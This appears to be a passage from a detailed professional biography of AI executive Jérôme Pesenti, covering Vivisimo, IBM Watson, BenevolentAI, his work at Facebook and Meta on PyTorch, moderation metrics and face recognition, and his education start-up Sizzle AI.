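# Jérôme Pesenti: a professional biography

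## What did Pesenti do before he joined Facebook?

Jérôme Pesenti, a French-born computer scientist, co-founded the search company Vivisimo in Pittsburgh in 2000. He joined IBM when it bought Vivisimo in 2012, and ran the technology behind IBM's Watson services. He then spent a little over a year at BenevolentAI, a London company that uses artificial intelligence to look for new medicines, before Facebook hired him in January 2018 to lead its work on AI.

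| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| From autumn 1998 | Visiting scientist, Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh |
| June 2000 to May 2012 | Co-founder and chief scientist, Vivisimo |
| 2012 to 2014 | Chief scientist for big data, IBM |
| 2014 to 2016 | Vice president, IBM Watson (core technology and platform) |
| September 2016 to December 2017 | Chief executive of BenevolentTech, the technology division of BenevolentAI |
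| January 2018 to 2022 | Head of AI, Facebook (later Meta) |
| After Meta | Founder, Sizzle AI |
| From October 2025 | Chief technology officer, Campus |

Until Facebook, his raw material was nearly always text that people had written for other people: web pages, office documents, customers' questions, scientific papers.

### Education and the move to Pittsburgh

Pesenti studied at the École normale supérieure in Paris, one of the most selective schools in France. According to a biography the school published with one of his lectures, he went on to a DEA (a French research degree of the time) in cognitive science at Université Pierre et Marie Curie, then a doctorate in mathematics at Université Paris-Sud in 2000. *Jérôme Pesenti*, a profile on the French news site ActuIA, also lists a maîtrise (roughly a master's degree) in philosophy.

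Pesenti came to America partly because of conscription. France let students discharge their military service by spending sixteen months at a foreign university, and he was looking for such a placement. Raul Valdes-Perez, who taught computer science at Carnegie Mellon, was in Paris for a thesis defence and asked its chairman, a Professor Ganascia, to recommend students. Ganascia suggested Pesenti, who arrived in the autumn of 1998. Pesenti and Valdes-Perez recounted this ten years later in ArnoldIT's *An Interview with Raul Valdes-Perez and Jerome Pesenti*. If the school's date for his doctorate is right, he reached Pittsburgh before he had it, so "post-doc", as he later called his position there, fits only the end of his stay.

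### Vivisimo

Valdes-Perez put Pesenti, his visitor, on a research project and told him to drop it quickly if he couldn't find a route to a tenfold improvement. They found none and dropped it. The next project came out of a talk Valdes-Perez had heard in 1998, which made him wonder how a person might take in one or two hundred search results on a single screen instead of the usual ten.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's account, Valdes-Perez handed the problem to Pesenti, who, Valdes-Perez said, "started running with it, vastly improving the ideas that I had". Valdes-Perez had no company in mind, but Pesenti, who was taking business courses on the side, pushed for one. The university released the technology to them and they started Vivisimo in June 2000. Christopher Palmer, a doctoral student, joined at once and rewrote the program in a more efficient language, which made it run a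 hundred times faster. The university counts two founders, while ActuIA also counts Palmer. The company started with public money, including $500,000 from Pennsylvania and close to $1 million from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. The description of Pesenti's part comes from his business partner, who had every reason to be generous, but it is specific about what Pesenti did.

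Vivisimo sold software for document clustering, the automatic sorting of search results into labelled groups by topic. An ordinary search for "cell" returns one ranked list that mixes pages about biology, batteries and prisons. Vivisimo's software sent the query to one or more existing search engines, collected the top results and removed duplicates. It then compared the titles and short extracts of the results, not the full articles, and grouped those with similar wording. Extracts that mention membranes and proteins would form one group, those that mention chargers and lithium another, and those that mention inmates and guards a third. The software needed no prior list of the meanings of "cell". It derived both the groups and their names, which might be "biology", "battery" and "prison", from the words in that batch of results.

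Naming the groups was harder than forming them. In most uses of cluster analysis, a specialist studies the groups afterwards to work out what they have in common, but someone searching the web only glances at a folder's name. In a 2003 explanation of its method, Vivísimo called good descriptions the main research challenge in the field and said a label should be concise, understandable, accurate and distinctive. These requirements can conflict. "Cell" would be an accurate name for every folder in the example but wouldn't distinguish them, while "Lithium" is short and distinctive but wrong for a folder that also holds fuel cells.

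The company's answer was software that "interleaves the process of forming clusters and labelling them", as Valdes-Perez (2001) wrote in *ZDNet ranks Vivisimo top search tool*. In principle, the software could reject a group of very similar texts that no phrase describes in favour of a looser group with an obvious name. The programmers supplemented textual similarity with rules of thumb, partly of their own invention, about what people like to see in a list of folders. The company kept the exact algorithm proprietary.

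A result could go into more than one folder, so a page about biology classes in a prison could appear under both headings. The software ordered the folders by how many results each contained and how highly the search engine had ranked those results. The original list stayed unchanged on half the screen, so a bad folder did the user little harm. The company admitted that the software sometimes put articles where an expert would not, and that it could lump two meanings of a word together.

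The main alternative to clustering was a taxonomy, a list of categories drawn up in advance. Librarians at Northern Light, a rival search engine, maintained such a list, and people or software assigned its labels to every new document. The founders' favourite counter-example was Three Rivers Stadium in Pittsburgh, which the city had blown up to make way for two new sports grounds. Northern Light would file reports of the demolition under the construction industry. Clustering produced a folder called "Implosion", a category that no librarian would have thought to create. With clustering, however, experts could not count on finding the headings they expected.

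It is less clear whether people searched better with folders. Valdes-Perez told the search consultant Stephen Arnold that scientists using the Institute of Physics' publications could survey the top 200 to 500 results in the time they had needed for ten (Arnold, 2003, *Vivisimo*), but he was selling the product and repeating a customer's praise. A year later, Vivisimo.com received about two million queries in two weeks. Koshman, Spink and Jansen analysed them in *Web searching on the Vivisimo search engine* and still described real use of clustering systems as poorly understood.

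In September 2004 the company opened Clusty, a public metasearch engine that sent each query to several search engines and merged the results. It also covered news, blogs, business listings and gossip. Valdes-Perez told Search Engine Watch (*Vivisimo Launches New Meta Search Engine*) that the name was a play on clustering and that the domain was available for $9. By 2008 the founders were calling Clusty a demonstration site. They sold it to another company, Yippy, in 2010.

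The paying customers were organisations, the best known being the US government. Users had complained for nearly five years about the search on its web portal, FirstGov (now USA.gov). In September 2005 the General Services Administration, which ran the portal, announced a $1.8 million contract with Vivisimo and Microsoft, according to Nextgov's *FirstGov portal to soon offer better search organization* (2005). The new engine went live the following January, almost three months early. Vivisimo had built a working version before the agency chose a supplier, and the founders believed that this had decided the choice. Computerwoche's *In Google's shadow* reported that the agency retired 24 servers, halved its costs and went from 8 million searchable documents to 40 million. The extra documents came from Microsoft's index, so Vivisimo was only partly responsible for the improvement.

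The founders also learned where other firms' search engines fell short by selling clustering as an addition to them. They designed a complete search engine, Velocity, for use inside large organisations, where a single query has to reach many document stores, each with its own access rules. In March 2008, when the company was already profitable, they raised more than $4 million in venture capital to pay for salespeople and support.

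IBM announced the purchase of Vivisimo on 25 April 2012 without disclosing the price. It said in a statement, reproduced in KDnuggets' *IBM Advances Big Data Analytics with Acquisition of Vivisimo* (2012), that Vivisimo had more than 140 customers, including Airbus, Procter & Gamble, the US Air Force and the Social Security Administration, and that about 120 employees would move to IBM. In a guide for Vivisimo's customers, IBM gave 24 May as the date of the acquisition itself. IBM wanted the software for its "big data" business, which sold tools for data too large or too scattered for an ordinary database. It later sold the software as Watson Explorer.

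### IBM and the Watson platform

Pesenti's first title at IBM was chief scientist for big data. AI Business, which interviewed him in 2017, also lists him as chief technology officer for IBM's core big-data products. His more important job there began in 2014, when IBM set up a separate business group for Watson, the question-answering system that had won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He told the journalist Grant Brunner in 2015 that he was offered a place in the group after about a year at IBM. The École normale supérieure's biography has him leading Watson's research in 2012, before the group existed, so his own date is more likely to be right. He became vice president of Watson Core Technology. The Org's career profile, *Jerome Pesenti*, also lists him as vice president of the Watson Platform.

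Pesenti planned to split Watson into services that other companies could rent. If a firm wanted its app to understand speech, its programmers could send a recording over the internet to IBM's computers and receive a transcript, without the firm hiring machine-learning specialists or signing a consulting contract with IBM. Other services translated text, read it aloud or handled a conversation, and programmers could chain them together. In the example that Pesenti discussed in BigDATAwire's *IBM Watson Learns Deeply, So You Don’t Have To* (2015), one service turns a caller's speech into text, a second finds the answer, a third manages the dialogue and a fourth speaks the reply. IBM did most of the training in advance. Customers supplied extra data, such as how to pronounce or spell unusual words, but never had to build a model. Pesenti called this "shrink-wrapping" AI.

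He told Brunner frankly where it went wrong. A question-answering program can easily look perfect when you show it to your boss, he explained, because you know which questions it can handle, but it fails when real users phrase things in ways nobody planned for. His remedy was a "blind set" of real questions that the designers never use while building the system, so that the score on them predicts how it will perform in the world. He found that customers struggled with the idea because ordinary software testing starts from a list of known inputs and correct outputs.

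Much of his group's research was on deep learning, which the original Watson had not used. Deep learning means training a neural network with many layers on large amounts of data. Each layer is a set of simple calculations whose results feed the next. The network starts with arbitrary settings and produces a guess about an example, such as which word a stretch of sound represents. The training program measures the error and adjusts millions of settings slightly to reduce it, repeating this over a huge number of examples. Older systems depended on experts to decide which features of the sound or sentence mattered. With deep learning, Pesenti told BigDATAwire, "you can throw raw data at it" and the system works out the features itself. This makes it easier to apply to a new subject, though it needs far more data and processing power.

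In a late 2022 podcast interview, published as Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti*, Pesenti said that the *Jeopardy!* machine relied on traditional language processing and very little machine learning, which he called "a bit of a dirty secret". Physics Today's *IBM adds deep-learning capability to Watson* (2015) similarly describes a system that combined language interpretation with statistical analysis of text and gained deep learning years after the broadcast. Watson had become famous with the older methods, and Pesenti's teams were rebuilding it with deep learning. He had five teams on deep learning in 2015, and IBM had just begun a partnership with the Montreal laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in the field. On a standard test using telephone conversations, his team had cut the error rate to 8 percent. The next-lowest rate published by a competitor, he told Brunner, was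 12.6 percent, and people made errors at a rate of about 4.5 percent.

The cloud services attracted programmers. *IBM Adds New Services to Watson Developer Cloud* (Taft, 2015) reported that IBM counted more than 5,000 partners and 6,000 apps by February 2015. The catalogue grew from seven services in 2013 to more than 25 about two years later. IBM also pursued large custom projects for big institutions, including the cancer centres MD Anderson and Memorial Sloan Kettering. In 2015 Pesenti cited the hospitals as one of Watson's advantages, but by 2022 he was scathing about the custom projects. He told Weights & Biases that a company should be "impatient for profit and patient for revenue", and that IBM had done the reverse. It signed very large engagements, "promising the moon", on which it might spend $10 billion to make $1 billion, sums he meant as an illustration. He still thought the decision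 to bet on commercial AI as early as 2013 had been bold and correct.

IBM made its case for Watson by pointing to its reach. In October 2014 it announced Watson clients on six continents and in more than 25 countries, a new headquarters in New York, and a Spanish bank that was helping to teach the system Spanish (IBM, 2014). Its executives spoke of transforming industries. These figures don't measure profit, which was the subject of Pesenti's complaint, and one would expect a company in a hurry for revenue to count the countries where it had clients.

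His verdict favours the half of Watson that he ran, but he criticised that half too. IBM "didn't have much of a cloud", so the services he was selling had weaker infrastructure behind them than they would have had at Amazon or Microsoft. He said he felt stuck, because the strategy was right but the infrastructure was wrong for it.

### BenevolentAI

He left in September 2016 for BenevolentAI, which former managers of the drug company Proximagen had started in 2013 out of frustration with the pace of drug discovery. The problem, its chairman Ken Mulvany told The Register in *IBM's AI guru leaps over to Brit biz benevolent.ai*, is that papers are added to the medical database PubMed faster than any human brain can absorb them, and some of what they report is speculative or false.

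The company's approach was close to Pesenti's earlier work on text. Programs search papers, patents and clinical-trial reports for the names of genes, proteins, diseases and drugs, and for reported relations between them. The results go into a knowledge graph, a network in which each item is a point and each reported relation is a line. Suppose one paper reports that a protein raises the activity of a gene, and another, from a different field, links that gene to a lung disease, but neither connects the protein with the disease. In the graph, the protein and the disease are two steps apart, and a model trained on the known lines can propose a direct link between them. If the link is real, the protein is a possible drug target, a molecule in the body whose behaviour a medicine might change. The link remains a guess until scientists test it, and false claims in the literature will produce false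 suggestions. Pesenti's division also worked on algorithms that predict how molecules will behave and design new ones. He told AI Business that the company stood apart because his engineers sat with its drug scientists every day.

Sources disagree about Pesenti's title at BenevolentAI. AI Business introduced him as the company's CEO, and he told Weights & Biases that he had been recruited as "co-CEO". The Register wrote in 2016 that he would head the technology division. Team Digitale's *Jerome Pesenti*, an Italian government page from September 2017, gives the more exact title of chief executive of that division, BenevolentTech. The Org gives the same title and also lists him as a member of BenevolentAI's board. Chief executive of BenevolentTech is therefore the safest description. He may have used "co-CEO" to mean that he shared in running the company, but no source from his time there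 uses the term.

In January 2017 he forecast that within five years BenevolentAI would have "a large number of successful drug programs" and would be branching out into fields such as energy and materials. He left for Facebook that December. The five years ended in early 2022, and that year the company went public in Amsterdam by merging with a shell company that already had investors' money. Citeline's *BenevolentAI Goes Public In Europe’s Largest SPAC* reported a valuation of €1.5 billion. The share price then fell dramatically, according to BusinessCloud. Mulvany, who had left the board at the listing, returned after a boardroom coup and planned further redundancies. MedCity News counted two reorganisations in less than two years. The second shifted the company back towards supplying its technology to other drug makers and finding partners earlier for its own compounds. Its shares left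 the Amsterdam exchange in March 2025 after a merger with another company, which kept the BenevolentAI name. Pesenti had left more than four years before the listing, so little of this can count against him, but his forecast was much too hopeful.

By 2022 he blamed the field's slowness partly on its complexity. Finding a target, designing a molecule, understanding the biology and running the trials each require different expertise, and he could list dozens of places where AI might help with one piece. He thought the larger obstacle was that drug companies defer to influential specialists, known in the industry as key opinion leaders, and use computer models mainly to justify choices they have already made, so a better model changes little. He wanted a "Tesla revolution", in which a technology company takes on the whole business itself, as Tesla did with cars. He thought this could cut the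 billion-dollar cost of a drug tenfold by reducing the number of candidates that fail.

A similar attempt is now under way. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Isomorphic, a company that applies AI to drug design, raised $5 billion in 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved into biotechnology. He expects AI to help produce better drugs faster, but doubts that it will cure most diseases within ten years.

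## What did he run at Facebook and Meta, and what came of it?

Pesenti joined Facebook in January 2018 as its first vice president of AI and took charge of two groups. Facebook AI Research (FAIR), founded in 2013 by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, was the company's fundamental research laboratory. The Applied Machine Learning group put AI into products such as the News Feed. LeCun told Quartz that both groups had reported to the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, who no longer had time for them. They now reported to Pesenti, who reported to Schroepfer.

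Pesenti's job at Facebook was new, and FAIR kept its own management. LeCun, who had become chief AI scientist some months before, still set the direction of the research but now reported to Pesenti, who handled the day-to-day management. LeCun had helped with the search to fill the job, and told Quartz he was "quite happy" to hand that work over. Quartz, which broke the story, wrote that Pesenti "succeeds" LeCun as head of the laboratory, and some accounts of Pesenti's career still say only that. LeCun corrected this within days, writing "He is not replacing me as director of FAIR" in a post quoted in City AM's *Facebook hires Jerome Pesenti, an expert from UK startup BenevolentAI*.

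In *Facebook as an AI company*, a 2020 conversation with the investor Matt Turck, Pesenti said his team worked on improving Facebook's products, building software tools for AI engineers inside and outside the company, and research. Thousands of people at Facebook worked mainly on machine learning, and "a good fraction" of them were on his team. The team did most of the company's AI research, but more of the machine-learning engineers worked in the product groups. He later said that his team had a few thousand people by the time he left.

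Pesenti said that publishing so much of the team's work made commercial sense because Facebook didn't sell AI, so it lost little by giving its models away and gained whenever outsiders improved them. He went "all in" on openness with support from Schroepfer and Mark Zuckerberg. In 2020 the team released BlenderBot, a chatbot that could hold a half-hour conversation. Pesenti warned that nobody could fully control what it would say and that it wasn't ready for products.

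### PyTorch

When Pesenti arrived, Facebook maintained two software frameworks for building and training neural networks. Researchers used PyTorch, products ran on Caffe2, and models moved from one to the other in a common file format called ONNX. The company had settled on this arrangement about two months earlier. Pesenti called it a "non-decision" in his interview with Weights & Biases, and he overturned it even though he thought a new executive should usually avoid big decisions early on.

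Pesenti told the team to pick one framework that programmers elsewhere would keep supporting, because he had seen companies stuck with technology that everyone else had abandoned. The team admitted that this ruled out Caffe2. Google's TensorFlow was the safe choice, as the only framework then both popular and ready for production, but the team chose PyTorch because they preferred its design and believed they could make it robust enough.

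In TensorFlow's original design, the programmer first laid out all of a neural network's calculations as a fixed graph, then ran data through it. PyTorch builds the graph while the program runs, so a researcher can stop halfway to inspect a number, or let the calculation take a different path for a long sentence than for a short one. Pesenti had already seen how much engineers liked this. At the start-up where he worked before Facebook, his team had agreed on TensorFlow but insisted on switching to PyTorch six months later.

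Facebook took more than four years to move nearly everything from Caffe2 to PyTorch, and the move was still unfinished in late 2022. Pesenti gave the PyTorch team two goals and refused to rank them: keep the framework pleasant for outsiders to use, and make it dependable enough for Facebook's products. These goals conflicted because production features tend to make software bloated. The engineers also had to write fast versions of new operations as soon as researchers took an interest in them, as happened with the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. If the engineers waited to see whether the trend would last, researchers would switch to another framework. Pesenti said that the tools for deploying and maintaining models at Facebook's scale remained an unsolved problem throughout his time there.

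Pesenti deserves credit for forcing the choice, but he didn't invent PyTorch. Adam Paszke, Sam Gross, Soumith Chintala and Gregory Chanan originally wrote it, and they released it about a year before he arrived. Pesenti attributed its popularity to the developers, "Soumith in particular", who had designed it around what researchers wanted to do. The choice paid off, and PyTorch has become the standard framework for AI research. Amazon contributed software for running PyTorch models, and Facebook worked with Google to make the framework run on Google's own AI chips. Lukas Biewald, who interviewed Pesenti for Weights & Biases, had seen PyTorch overtake TensorFlow in his company's usage logs. In September 2022 Meta handed the project to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software.

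### Ranking and advertising

The money came from recommender systems, which rank posts and ads by how likely each user is to respond to them. For each post Instagram could show you next, a model estimates how likely you are to watch it, like it or comment on it, and the app shows the most promising posts first. Ads are ranked similarly, but the company also weighs how much each advertiser will pay. A slightly better prediction is worth almost nothing for one person, but the gains add up because Facebook makes billions of these predictions a day.

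Pesenti told Weights & Biases that the return on this work justified his team's entire budget several times over. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible for a company that depends on advertising revenue. The claim also implies that advertising paid for the laboratory's less profitable research, such as its work on proteins. He found it "kind of disappointing" that AI's greatest success so far had been in advertisements. He ranked recommendations in apps like TikTok as its second-greatest success.

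### Moderation and the dispute over its figures

Pesenti ranked moderation, the removal of posts that break the platform's rules, as the second big use of AI at Facebook. The company had about 30,000 human moderators for billions of items a day. According to Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, it had few reliable automatic methods when it began to tackle the problem in earnest after the 2016 American election. FAIR had to help develop them.

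The team started with language, training one large model, XLM-R, on about a hundred languages at once and then training it further on specific jobs such as recognising hate speech or bullying. The model could use what it learned from languages with plenty of text to handle those with little. Pesenti told Kahn that RoBERTa, another of FAIR's language models, had made automatic moderation possible for languages such as Burmese, which have too little digital text to train their own systems.

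The words in a post often aren't enough to show whether it breaks the rules. A photograph of a rubbish tip and the caption "your new home" are each harmless, but together, in a reply to a refugee, they are an insult. Checking the picture and the caption separately would miss it. The team therefore built what Pesenti called fusion models, which convert the text, image and video into numbers and feed them into a single network, along with information about who posted the item and how people interacted with it. The network can then learn that a combination breaks the rules even when no part does. In 2020 Facebook ran a public contest for outside researchers on hateful memes of this kind. It made many of the examples for such contests from scratch, because users had never agreed to let the company share their posts.

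Another system found near-duplicates of posts that fact-checkers had marked as misleading, even if someone had altered the copies several times. It did this by comparing each marked post's numerical fingerprint with those of other posts.

Pesenti later said that AI took the first action in more than 95 percent of cases for problems such as hate speech and bullying, and that hate speech on the platform had fallen threefold since the company introduced AI. The first figure corresponds to the "proactive rate", which Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) defined as the share of removed hate speech that the company found before a user reported it. That rate was 23.6 percent in late 2017, just before he joined.

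In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal estimates that looked far worse, and Fox Business reprinted the start of the Journal's report as *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that Facebook's automated systems removed posts responsible for just 2 percent of the views of hate speech. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10 to 20 percent in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3 to 5 percent for hate speech and 0.6 percent for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. Pesenti was head of AI at the time of both estimates.

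These figures can all be true at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users publish 10,000 hateful posts in a week. Facebook removes 500 of them, of which its software found 485 first and users reported 15. The other 9,500 stay up and attract 50,000 views, out of 100 million views across the platform.

| Measure | Calculation (invented numbers) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 485 of the 500 posts removed | 97% |
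| Share of hate speech removed | 500 of the 10,000 hateful posts | 5% |
| Prevalence | 50,000 of 100 million views | 0.05% |

The proactive rate ignores the 9,500 posts that Facebook missed. It can even rise when the software gets no better. If the company made reporting harder, so that users' reports led to 5 removals instead of 15, the rate would climb to 485 out of 490, or 99 percent. According to the Journal, something similar happened: in 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made the technology look more successful in the company's public statistics. (The internal estimates counted views instead of posts, and only automated removals, but the logic is the same.)

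Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), he argued that counting removals was the wrong way to measure it. The software deletes a post only when it rates the post very likely to be hate speech, because a looser rule would also delete posts by people describing or condemning abuse they had suffered. It shows less certain cases to fewer people or sends them to human reviewers. Rosen preferred to measure prevalence, the share of all views that are of hate speech, which was about 0.05 percent and had almost halved in three quarters. He conceded that the proactive rate, by then above 97 percent, "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

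Rosen was right that prevalence comes closer to what users see. But even a tiny share of Facebook's traffic is a lot of hate speech. When the company first published the measure, at 10 to 11 views in every 10,000, the Anti-Defamation League, an American civil rights group, calculated that this could mean 10 billion views of hate speech a week (Fortune, 2020). An average also doesn't show who sees it. Pesenti himself said that the threefold fall didn't mean people felt the improvement, or that it held everywhere in the world, since so much depends on language and culture.

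His threefold figure is hard to check because Facebook didn't publish the prevalence of hate speech until November 2020, long after it had begun using AI against it, so there is no public baseline. Published prevalence had halved by the autumn of 2021. His 95 percent figure is well supported, but readers can infer very little from it about how much hate speech the software caught.

### Face recognition

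On 2 November 2021, five days after the company changed its name from Facebook to Meta, Pesenti announced in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that Meta would shut down the system that recognised people in Facebook photos. For each person who had opted in, the system stored a template, a numerical summary of the face, and compared new pictures against it. More than a third of the site's daily users, about 640 million people, had opted in. Meta promised to delete more than a billion templates.

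Pesenti wrote that the uses of the technology had to be weighed against "growing societal concerns", and that regulators had yet to set clear rules. He acknowledged that Facebook's automatic image descriptions for blind users, which had named people in about 4 percent of photos, would from then on only count them. The company would keep working on narrower uses, such as letting someone back into a locked account.

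He didn't mention the lawsuits. Earlier that year Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under an Illinois privacy law, and its face-scanning had contributed to a $5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2021, *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data*). The company was also facing a scandal over documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the decision to shut down the system as an admission that the technology was "inherently dangerous". John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had first complained to the regulator in 2011, called it "far, far too late".

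Meta shut down the service but intended to keep DeepFace, the underlying software, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). Pesenti's post also left room for face recognition on people's own devices. In June 2026 WIRED found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag in the app for Meta's smart glasses. The feature appeared designed to identify people in front of the camera, according to Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that Meta removed the code within days. A month later Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was exploring the idea, partly to help visually impaired people, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms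 facial recognition in AI glasses*. Pesenti had singled out the loss to blind users in 2021.

### The research supercomputer

In January 2022 Meta unveiled the AI Research SuperCluster, which it had begun planning two years earlier. According to Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022), the cluster had 6,080 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and would have 16,000 by the end of the year. A language model with tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable settings of a network, would take three weeks to train instead of nine. Meta wanted to eventually train models with more than a trillion parameters.

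The machine also let researchers train on material from Meta's own services, such as real examples of harmful posts, whereas their previous cluster, from 2017, had used only public data sets. Meta kept the machine off the open internet and encrypted the data until just before training. The company first said that a review would confirm that all such data was properly anonymised. Four days later it added that some audio, images and video couldn't be fully anonymised and would need other privacy safeguards.

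Pesenti, who later called the cost "staggeringly expensive", left before the expansion was complete. The cluster eventually reached 16,000 GPUs, and Meta (2024) credited it with helping to build the company's first generation of advanced AI models. These included Llama, the family of large language models that Meta began releasing in 2023, after Pesenti had left.

### The end of the central AI group

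By 2022 Pesenti had decided that a central AI organisation was holding the company back. Bosworth wrote in Meta's announcement of 2 June (Meta, 2022) that Pesenti had spent several months on a plan to break up the organisation. A central group could build something once for everyone, but it struggled to integrate its work deeply into each product. Under the plan, the product groups would own the AI systems they used, provided they also invested in advancing the technology.

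The teams working on moderation, recommendations, advertising and commerce went to product engineering. Responsible AI, which Pesenti's organisation had started, joined the Social Impact team, and the group working on AI for augmented reality moved to Reality Labs, Meta's division for headsets and glasses. FAIR kept its mission and moved to the research arm of Reality Labs, under Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun. Pineau would also lead a committee tracking AI across the company.

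Pesenti was to leave in mid-June, after helping with the first stage. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) also reported that he had helped design the new structure, and that the move was unrelated to the resignation of chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, announced a day earlier. Neither account gives his reasons for leaving, but the plan left no central group for him to run.

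Three years later Meta centralized its AI work. In June 2025 Zuckerberg combined the company's AI product teams, its model builders and FAIR into Meta Superintelligence Labs under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, according to Fortune (2025). The reversal is only weak evidence against Pesenti's plan, because the goal had changed. Pesenti had been trying to get AI into dozens of existing products, and the people who build those products may well be the best ones to do that. Zuckerberg now wanted to build superintelligence, and a central team is much better suited to training a few enormous models.

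## Why did he turn to education, and what became of Sizzle AI?

After leaving Meta, Pesenti went kite-surfing and started writing code again. He had been a manager for about ten years and hadn't programmed since before IBM bought Vivisimo. He told Weights & Biases in late 2022 that he wanted to find out whether he really understood PyTorch, and that he planned to write a transformer from scratch. He was also looking for his next company.

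He had already built one firm that sold software to other businesses and didn't want to build another. He thought insurers, banks and hospitals would buy AI in small pieces and improve slowly whatever he did. He wanted to change a whole field, and was choosing among drug discovery, transport and education. He planned to pick one and bet on it, even if his chance of success was only 1 percent.

He turned to education partly because he was disappointed that AI had succeeded most in advertising. A year later he told Fore and Suarez (2023), in *Meta’s top AI executive left the company for the world of edtech*, that his team's work at Meta had done a lot for the company's profits but that "the jury's still out" on whether it had improved anyone's life. He said he had realised, partly during the pandemic, that he wanted to do something more clearly useful.

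### The contest with TikTok

Pesenti thought schools were competing with apps such as TikTok for teenagers' attention and were "completely outgunned". Millions of people make videos for TikTok, and its software works out what each viewer likes, while everyone in a classroom gets the same lecture. He wrote in Ed Post's *Education Has an Engagement Problem, and AI can Help Fix it* that two people who open new accounts and scroll for half an hour end up with entirely different feeds. He saw no reason why software couldn't personalise learning in the same way.

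His daughters sent him maths videos from TikTok, but he doubted that watching them was a good way to learn, and he didn't want to put lessons on the app. He preferred practice, and complained that educational software didn't constantly test him to answer the questions he cared about: "What are my gaps, what do I need to practice next?"

Choosing exercises is harder than choosing videos because the feedback comes later. Viewers keep watching a video or swipe away within seconds, but an exercise's value becomes clear only when the learner faces a similar problem without help. Engagement can also be misleading, since a student who can already add fractions might happily do fifty more sums and learn nothing. The software therefore needs a good estimate of what she knows, and sometimes has to set a problem she would rather skip.

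### The homework app

Pesenti founded Sizzle AI in 2023 and released its app that August. Students typed in a homework problem, scanned it or uploaded a photo. Several AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, broke the solution into steps, and the app turned the steps into multiple-choice questions. For the equation 3x + 5 = 20, the first question might be whether to subtract 5 from both sides or add 5, and the next might be what to do with 3x = 15. A student who pasted the same equation into ChatGPT would probably get the whole solution at once. The app worked best for science and maths.

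Students could still get answers from Sizzle. One App Store reviewer was pleased that "you can just tell it to give you the answer". Pesenti told the podcast host Sarlin, in *Sizzle AI and the Rise of the AI Study Companion*, that Sizzle tried to make students think through the steps first. But anyone who only wanted the answer could go to ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, he said, so a homework app could not withhold answers forever. He thought teachers would have to rethink homework, and expected schools to set some tests with AI and some without.

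Decent evidence supports making students work through the steps. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) compared six experiments in which researchers gave everyone the same AI tool but steered some learners away from ready-made answers. In four of the six, the steered learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would lift an average student past about 8 percent of the class. In one of the other two, students learned no more from a tutor that guided them in stages than from ChatGPT.

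Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, which found better results for ordinary chatbots than Pesenti's contrast would imply. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use any AI tool scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and they scored 0.21 higher a week later. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. A handful had it write the essay, and the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than those of students who had never had access to it.

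An ordinary chatbot can therefore teach a student who wants to learn. Sizzle's steps would matter more for students who would otherwise copy the answer, but those students were also the most likely to demand the answer from Sizzle or go elsewhere for it.

### From homework to practice

Pesenti came to see homework help as the easy part, because students already wanted it. The app grew faster than he had expected, but getting students to practise when no homework was due took much longer.

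His first attempt was the Sizzle Feed, an endless stream of short exercises on whatever subject the user chose. Later versions concentrated on helping students prepare for tests. A student with a physics test coming up would upload the teacher's study guide, and the software would break it down into the skills the student needed. For each skill, it generated multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions for as long as the student kept going, and showed the student's proficiency rising. A student with four days until the test could also get a plan for each day. Pesenti compared Sizzle to the language app Duolingo and intended to copy its streaks, which reward people for practising every day.

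He said he knew from Meta how to optimise a stream of short items. Large language models let him cheaply write an almost unlimited number of exercises on any subject, which he could not do before.

Sizzle offered the app directly to users, most of whom were between 15 and 25. Pesenti avoided selling to school districts because the people who choose software there don't use it, so the company with the best sales force can beat the one with the best product. The app was free at first, and several reviewers begged the company to keep it that way. Sizzle later added subscriptions for unlimited courses and its most advanced models.

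In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an idea very close to Pesenti's, though not his product. They ran a five-month programming course in ten high schools in Taipei and gave every student the same lessons and AI chatbot. Software chose the difficulty of each practice problem for a random half of the students, while the other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

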